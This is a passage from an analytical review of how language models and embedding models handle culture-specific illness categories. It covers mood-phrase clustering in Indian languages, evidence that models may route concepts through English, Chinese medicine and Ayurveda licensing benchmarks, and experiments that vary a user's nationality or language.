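When a Khmer child misuses the word *khyâl*, relatives who live with the illness correct the child. A model is corrected in post-training, and few of the people who compare its answers are likely to speak Khmer. A chatbot also cannot fetch the relatives or do the coining, so it can take little part in the negotiation over relief that Good described. This limits the help it can give a sufferer more than it limits what it can infer.

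If competent use means drawing the right inferences, the objection implies that models should do worse with what people act out than with what they write about. For example, they should explain dhat well, since Ayurvedic tradition has an explicit theory of semen loss, but do badly at judging what a wife means by serving lukewarm tea. If a model drew the right inferences in both cases, a critic could still deny that it understands a category, but no test of its answers could then settle the dispute.

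### Mood phrases in eleven languages

*Lost without translation* (Shivaprakash, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether embeddings capture the way people in India describe their moods. In an online survey, mental health professionals, people who had lived with mental illness and caregivers reported how patients answer the question "How has your mood been for the past two weeks?" The survey covered four mood states: depression, euthymia (normal mood), euphoric mania and dysphoric mania, in which the person is typically irritable or agitated. Removing duplicates and irrelevant entries left 247 phrases in 11 languages, including English. More than half were in Bengali or Hindi, and only four each were in Punjabi and Manipuri.

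Shivaprakash and colleagues turned each phrase into an embedding, sorted the embeddings into four groups by k-means clustering, and checked whether the groups matched the four moods. K-means clustering divides points into a chosen number of groups without using labels. It starts with one provisional centre per group, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these last two steps until no point changes group. For example, if the points are 1, 2, 9 and 10 and the centres start at 1 and 2, the procedure first assigns 2, 9 and 10 to the second centre, which moves to their average, 7. The number 2 is now closer to the centre at 1, so it changes group, leaving {1, 2} and {9, 10}.

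Their main measure of the match was the adjusted Rand index, which counts pairs. Suppose there are six phrases, three from depressed patients and three from manic ones. They form 15 pairs, and 6 of these pairs share a mood. A program puts two of the depressed phrases in one group and the other four phrases in a second group. Now 7 pairs share a group, and 4 of those also share a mood. Random groups of the same sizes would give 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 such pairs on average, and the index takes the average of 6 and 7, which is 6.5, as the maximum. The score is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement:

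(4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) ≈ 0.32

A perfect match scores 1 and random sorting scores about 0. Here, misplacing one phrase out of six lowered the score to 0.32, so fairly good sorting can get a middling score.

The researchers combined this index (50 per cent of the total) with normalised mutual information (40 per cent), which measures how much information a phrase's group gives about its mood. The remaining 10 per cent came from two measures, one of whether each group held a single mood and the other of whether each mood stayed in a single group. The researchers compared seven conditions, most of them with two embedding models.

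| Text that the embedding model received | Composite score |
|---|---|
| 1. Original phrases in Roman script | 0.003 (Gemini), 0.006 (MiniLM) |
| 2. Original phrases in native scripts | 0.002 (Gemini), 0.002 (IndicBERT) |
| 3. English from Sarvam's translation service | 0.114 (Gemini), 0.098 (MiniLM) |
| 4. English from Sarvam-M, a language model for Indian languages | 0.107 (Gemini), 0.024 (MiniLM) |
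| 5. English from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.601 (Gemini), 0.191 (MiniLM) |
| 6. English from bilingual psychiatrists | 0.616 (Gemini), 0.264 (MiniLM) |
| 7. English versions translated again into Chinese | 0.671 (Qwen) |

The sorting was right for 31 per cent of phrases with native scripts and IndicBERT, a model built for Indian languages, compared with 30 per cent if every phrase had been called "depression". Accuracy rose to 81 per cent with the psychiatrists' English and to 84 per cent with the Chinese.

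The fifth condition in Shivaprakash and colleagues' study counts against their broad conclusion that current models cannot meaningfully represent mood states directly from Indian languages. In that condition, Gemini 2.5 Pro read the original phrases and produced English that worked almost as well as the psychiatrists'. It could hardly have done so without picking up the moods. The failure therefore lies in the embedding models or the clustering.

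Clustering may be much of the problem. K-means separates data by whatever differences are largest, and in a mixture of 11 languages these may be differences of language. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, 2026) gives reason to suspect this. Martins and Dunn took the same sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and French and computed the average embedding for each language in a small Llama model. In the layers they highlight, 98 or 99 per cent of sentences lay nearest the average for their own language. Translating everything into English removes such differences. An embedding could contain information about mood that k-means misses, and clustering each language separately would help to show whether it does.

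The native-script versions also contained errors. The program that generated them from entries in Roman letters repeatedly spelled the Hindi *mann* ("mind" or "heart") as a different word meaning "honour", and it wrote the Punjabi phrases in the script used for Hindi. Results were no better with the Roman versions, so misspelling cannot fully explain the poor results.

The gain from Chinese is hard to interpret for another reason. Shivaprakash and colleagues attribute it to the Qwen model's extensive training in Chinese, but they did not run that model on the English phrases. The improvement may therefore come from the embedding model rather than the language. Changing the embedding model had already raised the score for the psychiatrists' English from 0.264 to 0.616. The difference between 81 and 84 per cent is also only about seven phrases.

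The study's "correct" groups were psychiatric mood states, and self-described mental health professionals supplied 228 of the 254 unique responses. The study therefore measures how well a program can recover psychiatric categories from phrases that clinicians mostly attribute to their patients, not whether the program groups the phrases as the speakers would.

The phrase list shows how far these can diverge. Two Kannada phrases that say the mind is very *chanchala*, or restless, differ only in the verb, and the psychiatrists gave both the same English translation. The list classes one as depression and the other as dysphoric mania, so a program lost marks for grouping them together, as a Kannada speaker probably would. It also classes the Hindi for "It's been fine" as dysphoric mania. Some patients may say this, but no competent speaker could infer the diagnosis from the words.

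Translation also involved some interpretation. A Kannada phrase that literally says the head gets very hot became "I get very worked up". The English is reasonable and makes the mood easier to classify, but it omits the heat. If heat matters to how the speaker explains or treats the trouble, a higher score here comes with losing the local category.

### Matching kufungisisa to a questionnaire

A much smaller test did involve a local illness category. A developer of Harmony, a free online tool that matches similar questions from different questionnaires, tried it on the Shona Symptom Questionnaire and the GHQ-12, a general mental health questionnaire from Britain. Harmony matched the question about *kufungisisa* to one about being able to concentrate on what you are doing.

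The developer thought the match "approximately OK" but wanted a native speaker to check it. The model could not handle English and Shona together, so the developer had put the GHQ-12 through Google Translate, then averaged each question's token vectors to get its embedding. Either poor translation or crude averaging could have produced the match. The GHQ-12 also asks about losing sleep over worry, which seems at least as close a match.

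A nearest-match procedure always returns a match, so even a better model would have had to choose one. Somebody who thinks too much may be unable to concentrate, but a question about concentration covers only a symptom. The Shona term also names a cause, which the procedure had no way to record.

### Whether models route concepts through English

English translation helped the embedding models in the Indian study, and some language models may take a similar step internally. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) examined four models with the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate states into the words they most resemble. When Llama 3.1 wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the English words "water" and "lake" appeared in its middle layers before it produced the French ones.

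Across many generated sentences, the English equivalent appeared first more often for nouns and verbs than for grammatical words. For Mandarin, it appeared first for 71 per cent of words in Gemma 2, which had the least multilingual training, and 41 per cent in Aya 23, whose training covered 23 languages. Schut and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards a topic by adding numbers to their internal states. Numbers derived from English sentences usually worked better than those derived from the language the model was writing in.

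Other researchers interpret such results differently. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) argues that the common medium may be concepts rather than English words. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers changed the language and the concept independently. On this view, the concepts lie near English words because English dominates the training text, not because the model translates anything. Martins and Dunn mention a version of Llama trained further on Chinese, in which Chinese took over the role of English. A model like that might represent *qì dǔ* better, but no developer is likely to train a large model mainly on Shona.

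In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) tested for concepts shared across languages by intervening in the language model EuroLLM. They recorded the model's internal activity while it translated a word such as "mill" between several pairs of languages, and averaged the recordings. They then inserted the average while the model was translating "skirt" from Estonian into French. If the model writes *moulin*, French for "mill", the inserted activity must carry the concept in a form the model can use to write French, although none of it came from French. For most language pairs, inserting the average produced the intended word at least as often as ordinary translation did.

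The failures are more relevant to illness terms. The model often got rare concepts wrong. When it missed the exact word, it was more likely to give a broader term, such as "drink" for "liquor", than a narrower one. Words with several senses shifted towards the sense that the languages shared, so the French *avocat*, which can mean "avocado" or "attorney", became "attorney". A rare illness term whose local sense exists in only one language seems vulnerable to all three errors. *Nervios* could become "anxiety", and a "tired heart" could become ordinary fatigue. This evidence is indirect, because every word in the experiment had a translation in the other languages, and the averaging itself would tend to remove a sense peculiar to one language.

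Larger models may depend less on a representation space close to English. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) reports that they tend to process each language in a separate region, while smaller models stay in a shared region closest to English. The larger models' answers became less reliable as they moved away from the shared region. A model could therefore represent a local illness term as distinct but answer questions about it less reliably.

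The influence also runs from other languages to English. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models that differed only in their training text. Some learned only English, while others learned English and one of eight other languages. The researchers measured where 1,000 English concepts lay between pairs of opposites, such as where "wedding dress" lay between red and white. The bilingual models differed from the English-only models by more than the English-only models differed from one another, and the difference was greatest in the middle layers. More Mandarin text might therefore change what a model associates with the English word "heart". However, these models saw far less text than a commercial model does, and half of the bilingual models' training was in the second language.

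Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026), in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, come closest to testing terms without an English equivalent. They took 19 Korean emotion words with no one-word English translation and 27 English ones with none in Korean, and measured the distance from each to the nearest word in the other language. They repeated this with different models, layers and ways of aligning the two languages. In at least 94 per cent of these set-ups, the untranslatable words tended to lie further from their nearest neighbour than translatable words did. A classifier that used these distances identified 18 of the 19 Korean words and 26 of the 27 English ones, but also wrongly flagged some translatable words.

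So a model can represent a word with no English equivalent separately from the nearest English word. But Jung and colleagues used models trained only on Korean and English, and they took embeddings from the first and last layers, not the middle layers where other researchers found a bias towards English. A word's embedding may also be far from those of English words because the model has seen the word too rarely to learn its meaning, which is a real possibility for *kufungisisa*. Its distance from "rumination" would be encouraging only if the model also associated it correctly with debts, ancestors and pressure on the heart.

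## Examinations and case tests in Chinese medicine and Ayurveda

*Kufungisisa* may appear too rarely in training data for a model to learn what it means. Rarity would not explain a failure to learn the illness categories of Chinese medicine or Ayurveda, the classical medical tradition of India. Practitioners of both have written about these categories for some two thousand years, colleges teach them, and governments examine people who want a licence to practise. If language models can learn any illness category that biomedicine does not share, they should be able to learn these.

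### Syndromes in Chinese medicine

A practitioner of Chinese medicine prescribes for a syndrome, or *zheng*, as well as a disease. *A benchmark dataset for evaluating Syndrome Differentiation and Treatment* (Li, Guo et al., 2025) defines a syndrome as a summary of an illness's location, causes, nature, severity and likely outcome at one stage. The practitioner identifies the syndrome by looking at the patient (above all at the tongue), listening and smelling, asking questions and feeling the pulse. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (Xie, Tang et al., 2026) calls this procedure *bianzheng*, or pattern differentiation, and states that its result guides the choice of herbs and their doses.

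Li and colleagues quote a principle of Chinese medicine, "different treatments for same disease". For example, two women who both meet the DSM-5 criteria for major depressive disorder could receive different diagnoses under a standard textbook of Chinese medicine.

| | Mei | Fang |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Sighing, a tight chest, a bloated ache under the ribs, belching | Brooding, poor sleep, palpitations, forgetfulness, little appetite |
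| Tongue and pulse | Thin coating; a "wiry" pulse, like a taut string | Pale tongue; a thin, weak pulse |
| Syndrome | Stagnation of liver *qi* | Deficiency of heart and spleen |
| Explanation | *Qi* that should flow has got stuck | The body makes too little *qi* and blood to nourish the heart |
| Prescription | *Chaihu Shugan San*, with bupleurum and cyperus to move the *qi* | *Gui Pi Tang*, with ginseng and astragalus as tonics and sour jujube seed for sleep |

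In Chinese medicine, the liver is the system that keeps *qi* moving and the spleen is the system that turns food into *qi* and blood, so neither matches the biomedical organ exactly. Giving either woman the other's prescription would be a mistake, because tonics would add to the *qi* that Mei cannot move, while bupleurum and cyperus would disperse *qi* that Fang cannot spare.

A psychiatrist might give both women the same antidepressant, and a clinic in Hunan in 1980 might have diagnosed both with neurasthenia. But the two syndromes are not simply subtypes of depression, since a practitioner may find stagnant liver *qi* in a cheerful woman with painful periods. Such categories are attractive for testing because the textbooks spell out each inference, from sighing and a wiry pulse to stagnation, and from stagnation to treatment with the herb bupleurum.

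### The traditional medicine chapter of ICD-11

The World Health Organization (WHO) includes these syndromes alongside diseases in ICD-11, the eleventh revision of its International Classification of Diseases, whose codes hospitals and governments use to record diagnoses. The syndromes appear in Chapter 26. According to *Incorporation of complementary and traditional medicine in ICD-11*, WHO's Western Pacific office began standardising terminology in 2004, and the effort produced a list of 3,259 technical terms from Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese medicine. *Pattern Classification in Kampo Medicine* reports that China and Korea drew on their own national standards when they helped write the chapter.

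The chapter separates traditional disorders, which are disease entities, from patterns (*zheng*). A clinic could therefore record both Mei's depression and her stagnant liver *qi*. *International Statistical Classification of Diseases and data gaps in traditional medicine* calls this dual coding.

However, the two codes do not have equal standing. WHO's *International Classification of Diseases* (2022) makes the traditional medicine chapter optional, excludes it from the reporting of deaths, and requires coders who use it to add a category from the ordinary chapters. A draft of the *Traditional Medicine Coding Guidelines* (2018) allowed them to use the traditional chapter alone. The later rule resembles the DSM-5's treatment of cultural concepts of distress, which clinicians may add to a diagnosis but not substitute for one.

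Critics object that the chapter rests on agreement among practitioners rather than scientific evidence, and that promoters of traditional medicine will present it as an endorsement. Similar distrust appears in Skeptical Inquirer's *The Health Wars* (2019), which attacks an earlier report under WHO auspices for declaring that acupuncture had proven effects on dysentery, hay fever and rheumatoid arthritis. Supporters answer that the chapter is a tool for counting diagnoses. The draft guidelines state that it does not judge whether any traditional treatment works, and health services that record these diagnoses can look for harms such as interactions between herbs and drugs.

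Both sides can be right, because a code records only that a practitioner made a diagnosis, but a patient who sees it listed near diabetes may well think it means more. In a European pilot by Hughes, Kostanjsek and colleagues (2017), in *World Congress Integrative Medicine & Health 2017*, 76 per cent of survey participants found the codes a meaningful way to classify disorders and patterns. This shows that the codes fit what practitioners do, but it doesn't show that their practice helps patients.

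WHO has since released a second module of the scheme, for Ayurveda and two other traditions practised in India, Siddha and Unani, according to Punjab Kesari's *WHO's ICD-11 introduces Module for Traditional Medicine* (2025). WHO's *ICD11 Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) reports that codes for traditional treatments, as opposed to diagnoses, are still in development.

### Licensing questions and practitioners' answers

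*TCMQA* (Huang, Lin and Lin, 2026) tested 29 language models on 38,279 multiple-choice questions from Chinese licensing examinations and practice papers for them. Each question had five options, and about 6 per cent had more than one right answer. The questions covered herbs, diagnosis, acupuncture, classical texts and the law on medical practice. Huang and colleagues also recruited 101 licensed practitioners for comparison. They collected three practitioners' answers to each of 4,801 questions, and a majority of the three was right 64.9 per cent of the time.

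The models' scores ranged from 19 per cent, about what guessing would give, to 78 per cent. Within each family, larger models did better, but family mattered more than size. The version of Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) scored 39.6 per cent, while a version of Qwen2, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 60.8 per cent with an eighth as many. Nine models, all from the Qwen family, beat the practitioners on the shared questions, and the best of them scored 86.7 per cent.

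Huang and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that Qwen's developers used far more Chinese text in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. But they did not measure any model's training text, and the model families also differ in design and later training. All 29 models were small enough to run on a personal computer, so the scores are weak evidence of how the strongest systems would perform.

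The practitioners' score of 64.9 per cent is also a weak benchmark. They spent a median of 23.5 seconds on a question, and no licence depended on the result. Their lowest score, 50.9 per cent, was on regulations, which few people remember in detail years after qualifying.

Practitioners and models also found different questions hard. On the 616 questions that all three practitioners got wrong, the best model scored 87.3 per cent, slightly above its average. Its mistakes seem almost unrelated to theirs. The model was wrong on 13.3 per cent of the shared questions, and the practitioners' majority was right on 64.9 per cent. If the two were unrelated, the majority would be right and the model wrong on 8.6 per cent of the questions (0.133 × 0.649), which is close to the actual 8.4 per cent.

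A likely reason is that practitioners forget what they never use, while a model's success depends on how often and how clearly the answer appeared in its training text. Some models may also have seen the questions, since part of the collection came from a web archive. Outscoring practitioners on this examination therefore does not show that a model is better at the kind of reasoning they use.

Huang and colleagues note that the models' lead over practitioners was smallest in subjects such as diagnosis and pattern differentiation, at about 15 points, compared with 37 points in regulations. The best model scored about the same in diagnosis and regulations, and its lead was smaller in diagnosis because the practitioners did better there. The smaller lead is therefore not evidence of a weakness in the model, although Huang and colleagues connect it with the need for clinical reasoning.

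### Learning the tradition from textbooks

A cleaner way to study the effect of training text is to change the text that a single model is trained on. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TCM-Eval*, did this with seven existing models. They assembled about 385,000 questions and answers from 18 official textbooks and 1,601 mock examinations, added step-by-step reasoning that led to the right answers, and trained the models further on this material. They then tested the models on 6,099 questions in the style of the national licensing examination, most of them from past examinations.

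The smaller models gained most. An 8-billion-parameter model built on Meta's Llama rose from 28.7 to 77.4 per cent, while Qwen3-32B, which started at 85.0, gained only three points. The Llama-based model probably learned less about Chinese medicine than its gain suggests. An ordinary Llama model of the same size scored 48.7 per cent without any of this training, so the low starting score may partly reflect trouble with the format.

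The examination also covers a good deal of biomedicine. Cheng and colleagues illustrate their best model's command of Chinese medicine with a question about the laboratory test doctors most often use to confirm epidemic meningitis. A high score therefore doesn't reflect only knowledge of non-biomedical categories, and some of the gain may come from better biomedical knowledge.

Memorised answers are another possible explanation. Cheng and colleagues checked for this with 600 newly written questions. The Chinese model Kimi K2 scored 93.3 per cent overall but 79.7 per cent on the new questions, which suggests that it had seen some of the old ones. Most other models lost only a few points, and OpenAI's GPT-4o lost none. GPT-4o also scored higher overall than the small Chinese model Qwen3-8B (74.2 per cent against 66.5), although Cheng and colleagues state the opposite in their text. A model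 therefore does not have to come from a Chinese company to answer many of these questions.

Even after these deductions, the improvement is hard to explain unless the models learned much of the material. They did so from text alone, without examining patients. This is good evidence that a model can learn about a non-biomedical category when enough people have written about it clearly, though using the category on a patient requires more than knowing about it.

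### Choosing a prescription and writing one

*LingLanMedBench* (Hua, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared how 14 models, from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to GPT-5, performed on past licensing questions and on clinical cases. The best model scored 95.5 per cent on the licensing questions, some of which Hua and colleagues suspect were in the training text. The clinical tasks used 2,000 case records by well-known physicians, each presented in two forms. In one, the model chose a syndrome, a treatment principle and a prescription from five options each, with wrong options drawn from similar cases. In the other, it wrote all three itself.

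Hua and colleagues scored the written answers by F1, which rises with overlap and falls with omissions and additions. Suppose a physician prescribed 10 herbs and the model 12, with 4 in common. F1 is twice the overlap divided by the total length of both lists, so the score is 8 / 22, or 36 on a scale of 100.

| Part of the case | Best accuracy when choosing from five options | Best F1 when writing the answer |
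|---|---|---|
| Syndrome | 86.9% | 22.9 |
| Treatment principle | 80.4% | 22.5 |
| Prescription | 90.6% | 32.7 |

The two columns use different scales, so the gap between them cannot be interpreted exactly. Still, models that nearly always picked out the physician's prescription wrote prescriptions that shared only about a third of its herbs. Multiple choice makes the task easier because a model can rule out prescriptions that plainly do not suit the patient without being able to compose one that does.

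Some of the low F1 scores must come from the answer key, which contains what one physician wrote. The full collection of just over 13,000 records covers 7,595 different syndromes, or more than one for every two cases. A second expert would often have worded the syndrome differently or chosen other herbs, and Hua and colleagues accept that one patient may fit several legitimate syndromes. They did not give the writing task to other physicians, so nobody can say whether an F1 of 32.7 is poor or ordinary.

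Li and colleagues deal with this problem differently in their benchmark, TCM-BEST4SDT, which includes 300 clinical cases. Patients often have more than one syndrome, so a question may have several right answers among its ten options. A model's score is the number of right options it picks, divided by the sum of all the right options and the wrong ones it picks. If two syndromes are right and the model picks one of them and a wrong one, it scores 1 / (2 + 1), or a third.

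Li and colleagues score prescriptions with a separate language model trained on expert ratings, rather than by counting the herbs shared with one physician's list. In each of 10,000 examples, experts rated six candidate prescriptions for a given syndrome. The model trained on these ratings judges how well a new prescription suits its syndrome. This method gives credit for a sound prescription that the original physician did not think of, but the model's mistakes also affect the scores.

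Li and colleagues tested 15 models and found that ShizhenGPT, a model trained for Chinese medicine, did better than the general-purpose models. Most of the other specialised models did worse than several of the general-purpose ones. Li and colleagues suggest that these specialised models were too small and were trained on too few real cases. Training on text about the tradition therefore helps, but the evidence does not show that specialised models are generally better.

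### Models and physicians on the same patients

Xie and colleagues compared language models with physicians on 60 real outpatient cases. They gave every case to 16 models available in September 2025. Sixty practising physicians each answered six cases, so every case had six human answers. Five senior practitioners then scored the answers without knowing who had written them. They scored nine aspects of each answer, from the syndrome to the doses and the advice to the patient.

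The best general-purpose models scored higher than the physicians. On a five-point scale, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.67 points higher, and Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 about 0.63 higher. DeepSeek-R1 beat the physicians' average in 58 of the 60 cases. The largest differences were in medical advice and instructions for taking the medicine, where several models scored more than a point higher. This may be partly because a busy physician tends to write only a line or two under those headings, while a model can easily write a paragraph.

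The result has other limitations. The patients were all adults, aged 26 to 83, but 11 of the physicians were paediatricians, and another 18 specialised in therapeutic massage or acupuncture. The physicians could state which cases they preferred, which helps, but as a group they may still have been poorly suited to prescribing herbs for kidney disease. The models' answers also had recognisable features, such as explanations in brackets, so the raters may sometimes have guessed which answers came from a machine.

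The average scores don't show how the prescriptions differed. Most of the leading models used more herbs than the physicians and a higher total dose. When both prescribed bupleurum, the herb that would move Mei's *qi*, the models gave 7.6 grams more on average. The models occasionally prescribed expensive ginseng, or even pangolin scales, which come from an endangered animal. Physicians kept prescriptions shorter and cheaper, and often planned to adjust them at the next visit.

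Xie and colleagues also found that models tended to judge symptoms separately and combine the results, whereas a practitioner would look for one underlying syndrome. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, added insomnia to a case that the physicians had treated as a cough or throat complaint, and included sour jujube seed in the prescription. Three of the four specialised models had a cruder fault. One of them, BianCang, diagnosed the lung disorder *feiwei* in 42 of its 60 answers, including those for a patient with kidney disease and one with breast cancer.

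The evidence that language models can use these categories competently is mixed but not discouraging. Given a case record, the strongest models of 2025 could arrive at a syndrome and a treatment that experts rated highly, though they did not always reason as a practitioner would. The records made the task easier because they already described the tongue and pulse in the tradition's own vocabulary, so a physician had done the examination and much of the interpretation. For example, "wiry pulse" strongly suggests stagnant liver *qi*, but a patient typing at home would not use the term.

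The study cannot show which medical framework the models use by default, because the prompt required a syndrome, a Western diagnosis and a prescription. Licensing questions cannot show this either, because they also make clear which medical tradition is meant.

The experts' ratings do not show that the herbs work, either. A senior practitioner can judge whether a prescription follows from a syndrome, but only a trial on patients can establish whether it helps them. Similarly, if a model passed an examination on Galen's four humours, that would not show that bloodletting cures fevers. Nor can scores on these tests establish whether a chatbot should recommend a remedy.

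### Ayurveda in English and Hindi

Ayurveda examinations allow comparisons between languages as well as between models. Devane, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *BhashaBench V1*, collected 74,166 questions from Indian examinations in agriculture, law, finance and Ayurveda. The Ayurveda part has 9,348 questions in English and 5,615 in Hindi. Nearly all are multiple-choice with at most four options, so guessing should score about 25 per cent.

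| Model | English (%) | Hindi (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.75 | 54.73 |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.25 | 54.78 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.38 | 37.03 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 50.70 | 42.26 |
| AyurParam (2.9B) | 41.12 | 38.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 35.31 | 29.67 |

All six models did better in English than in Hindi, although Ayurveda's classical texts are in Sanskrit and its patients and practitioners often speak Hindi. Patients who ask in Hindi therefore get less reliable answers. Some of the difference may come from content, because the Hindi questions are not simply translations of the English ones, but most of it is probably a general weakness in Hindi. GPT-4o scored 8.0 points lower in Hindi on Ayurveda and 7.8 points lower on law, so the gap was about the same in both subjects.

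GPT-4o scored 59.7 per cent overall in Ayurveda and 76.5 per cent in law. This is consistent with the idea that models do worse on subjects with less text to learn from. But the examinations also differ in difficulty, and GPT-4o scored even lower in finance than in Ayurveda.

In *AyurParam*, Gorugantu, Nauman and colleagues (2025) tried to supply the missing text. They collected about 1,000 books and documents in Sanskrit, Hindi, Marathi and English, and used a larger model to turn passages from them into some 4.75 million examples for training their own model, also called AyurParam. It scored 40.0 per cent over both languages, more than other models of its size and slightly more than the chat version of Gemma 2 27B, which is nine times larger. Their comparison did not include the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which scored 47.5 per cent.

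It is unclear how much the training helped. Devane and colleagues report identical scores for AyurParam and Param-1, the general model from which the same group made AyurParam. One of the labels is probably wrong, and the gain cannot be calculated without a separate score for Param-1. AyurParam's lead over models of similar size suggests that training on the books helped somewhat, but Cheng and colleagues' before-and-after comparison is much stronger evidence that such training works.

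Gorugantu and colleagues acknowledge that examination questions do not test realistic consultations or the safety of a model's advice. The questions also leave out most of what patients do with a category. An Ayurveda examination can include the theory of semen loss, but not what a man with dhat hopes to hear when he tells a doctor about his fear. *Kufungisisa* and ataque de nervios have no licensing examination, and far less text sets out the inferences step by step, so models will probably do worse with them than with *zheng*.

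## Experiments that vary the user's culture, language or beliefs

Researchers can study a model's default framing, which examinations cannot reveal, by sending it the same complaint many times and changing one detail about the sender, such as nationality, language or belief. Any consistent difference in the answers must then come from that detail. Most of these experiments concern depression or distress in general, so they provide only indirect evidence about a category like *qì dǔ*.

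### Depression symptoms for six nationalities

Many clinical studies have found that depressed patients in East Asia report bodily symptoms more often than Western patients, who tend to emphasise low mood. Sakai, An and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?*, tested whether language models reproduce this pattern. They told each model it was a person with depression from a particular country and asked it to choose its symptoms from a list of 14. Japan, China and India counted as Eastern, and the United States, Canada and Australia as Western. Five symptoms were somatic (bodily), such as tiredness and disturbed sleep, and nine were psychological, such as depressed mood and guilt.

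The researchers asked the models to choose one, three or five symptoms. Some prompts only named the nationality, while others also included an instruction to think carefully about which symptoms people of that background express. The models were GPT-4o and four small open ones with 7 or 8 billion parameters. This made 30 settings, and the researchers ran each one 100 times per country. They also tried MentaLLaMA, a model trained on mental health data, but excluded it because it did not choose symptoms. Its printed sample outputs contain a comment that the list is incomplete and a recommendation to see a professional.

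Sakai and colleagues defined a measure they call cultural alignment:

alignment = P(somatic | Eastern persona) − P(somatic | Western persona)

P is the share of the chosen symptoms that are somatic, averaged over the three countries in the group. For example, when GPT-4o chose one symptom and the prompt told it to consider culture, 73 per cent of its choices for Eastern personas were somatic, compared with 38 per cent for Western ones, so the alignment score is 0.73 − 0.38 = 0.35. A positive score matches the clinical pattern, and a score of zero means the model chose somatic symptoms equally often for both groups.

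In English, only 3 of the 30 settings matched the clinical pattern, and the other two positive scores were below 0.1. When the models chose three or five symptoms, the scores stayed close to zero because the models tended to pick tiredness, depressed mood and loss of interest whatever the nationality. Only tiredness is somatic, so a model that always picks these three has a somatic share of one third for every nationality and an alignment of zero. The models made much the same choices when the prompt didn't mention a nationality.

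The researchers then wrote the prompts for the Eastern personas in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi and compared the answers with the Western personas' answers in English. Alignment rose in 15 of the 30 settings, including all six for DeepSeek's model, but fell in all six for GPT-4o. In the example above, the Eastern share dropped from 0.73 to 0.51, which reduced the alignment to 0.51 − 0.38 = 0.13. The average change over the 30 settings was almost exactly zero. Using the local language affected some models, but not in a consistent direction.

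Sakai and colleagues suggest that English prompts may lead models to draw on how English-language writers portray Eastern patients rather than how those patients describe themselves. This may be true of DeepSeek's model, but it does not explain why GPT-4o did worse in the local languages.

A higher alignment score can reflect a stereotype. In one study that Sakai and colleagues cite, 60 per cent of Malaysian Chinese patients with depression presented with somatic symptoms, compared with 13 per cent of white Australians, a difference of 0.47. A model that gave every Chinese persona a bodily symptom and every Australian a psychological one would get the maximum score of 1 by exaggerating this difference. The clinical pattern also depends on whether researchers use interviews or questionnaires, and another of the cited studies found that Chinese patients were more likely than Canadians to report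 depressed mood.

The researchers also reversed the task by naming a symptom and asking which of two nationalities was more likely to express it. The answers matched the clinical pattern in 4 of 40 English settings. In 31, the model favoured the same nationality for both bodily and psychological symptoms. In the local languages, it usually favoured the Eastern nationality, which suggests that these models associate depression as a whole with Eastern countries when prompted in an Eastern language.

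### Why the symptom list repeats the category fallacy

All 14 symptoms came from a dataset based on the DSM-5, so a model could not answer with khyâl, *kufungisisa* or weak nerves even if it otherwise would have. The prompt also fixed the diagnosis in advance.

To take part in such an experiment, the Cantonese patient at Massachusetts General Hospital would first have had to accept that he had depression, which he never did. He could then have chosen tiredness, disturbed sleep and weight change from the list, but he could not have mentioned wind, cold or loss of blood. A model that played him this way would have matched the clinical pattern perfectly, but the results would have included none of his own explanation.

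The experiment assumes that the diagnosis is valid in Japan, China and India, so it cannot test whether the models commit Kleinman's category fallacy by making the same assumption. Sakai and colleagues acknowledge that the DSM-5 may not fully capture how depression appears outside the West, but adding symptoms to their list would not solve the problem. If they had added "blocked air" as a fifteenth item, it would have counted as another symptom of depression, whereas a Mandarin speaker may mean something else by it. They could have tested for the fallacy by leaving out the diagnosis and asking the models what was wrong with the person, although open answers are harder to score.

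Dividing symptoms into somatic and psychological creates a similar difficulty. Someone who reports a tired heart may be describing a single experience that is both. A model could therefore match the proportion of somatic symptoms reported in every country and still misrepresent how people there classify illness.

The experiment gives some evidence that these five models have a fairly fixed default framing of depression, and that naming a nationality hardly changes it.

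### The same text in English and Chinese

Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, changed only the language and left out nationality. They gave GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B several questionnaires measuring stigma towards mental illness, asking each item 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese. Scores were mostly higher in Chinese. On a five-point scale of how much a person would look down on themselves for seeking psychological help, GPT-4o averaged 2.86 in Chinese and 2.33 in English, while Qwen3 averaged 2.41 in Chinese and 2.20 in English.

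Some of the questionnaires ask what most people think of those with a mental illness, so a higher score on these may accurately describe public opinion in China rather than reflect prejudice in the model. This explanation works less well for the scale on seeking help because its items are in the first person.

The difference also affected practical judgements. When asked to spot stigmatising conversations, GPT-4o found 46.6 per cent in English and 42.8 per cent in Chinese, while Qwen3 found 54.7 and 44.1 per cent. Xu and Hu also asked the models to rate the severity of depression in 829 social media posts as minimal, mild, moderate or severe. GPT-4o rated 43 posts too low only in Chinese and 11 only in English. The figures for Qwen3 were 46 and 17. These are small fractions of the posts, and GPT-4o's overall accuracy was about 44 per cent in both languages. But both models underrated severity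 more often in Chinese, so a severely depressed person who writes in Chinese is somewhat more likely to receive too mild a rating.

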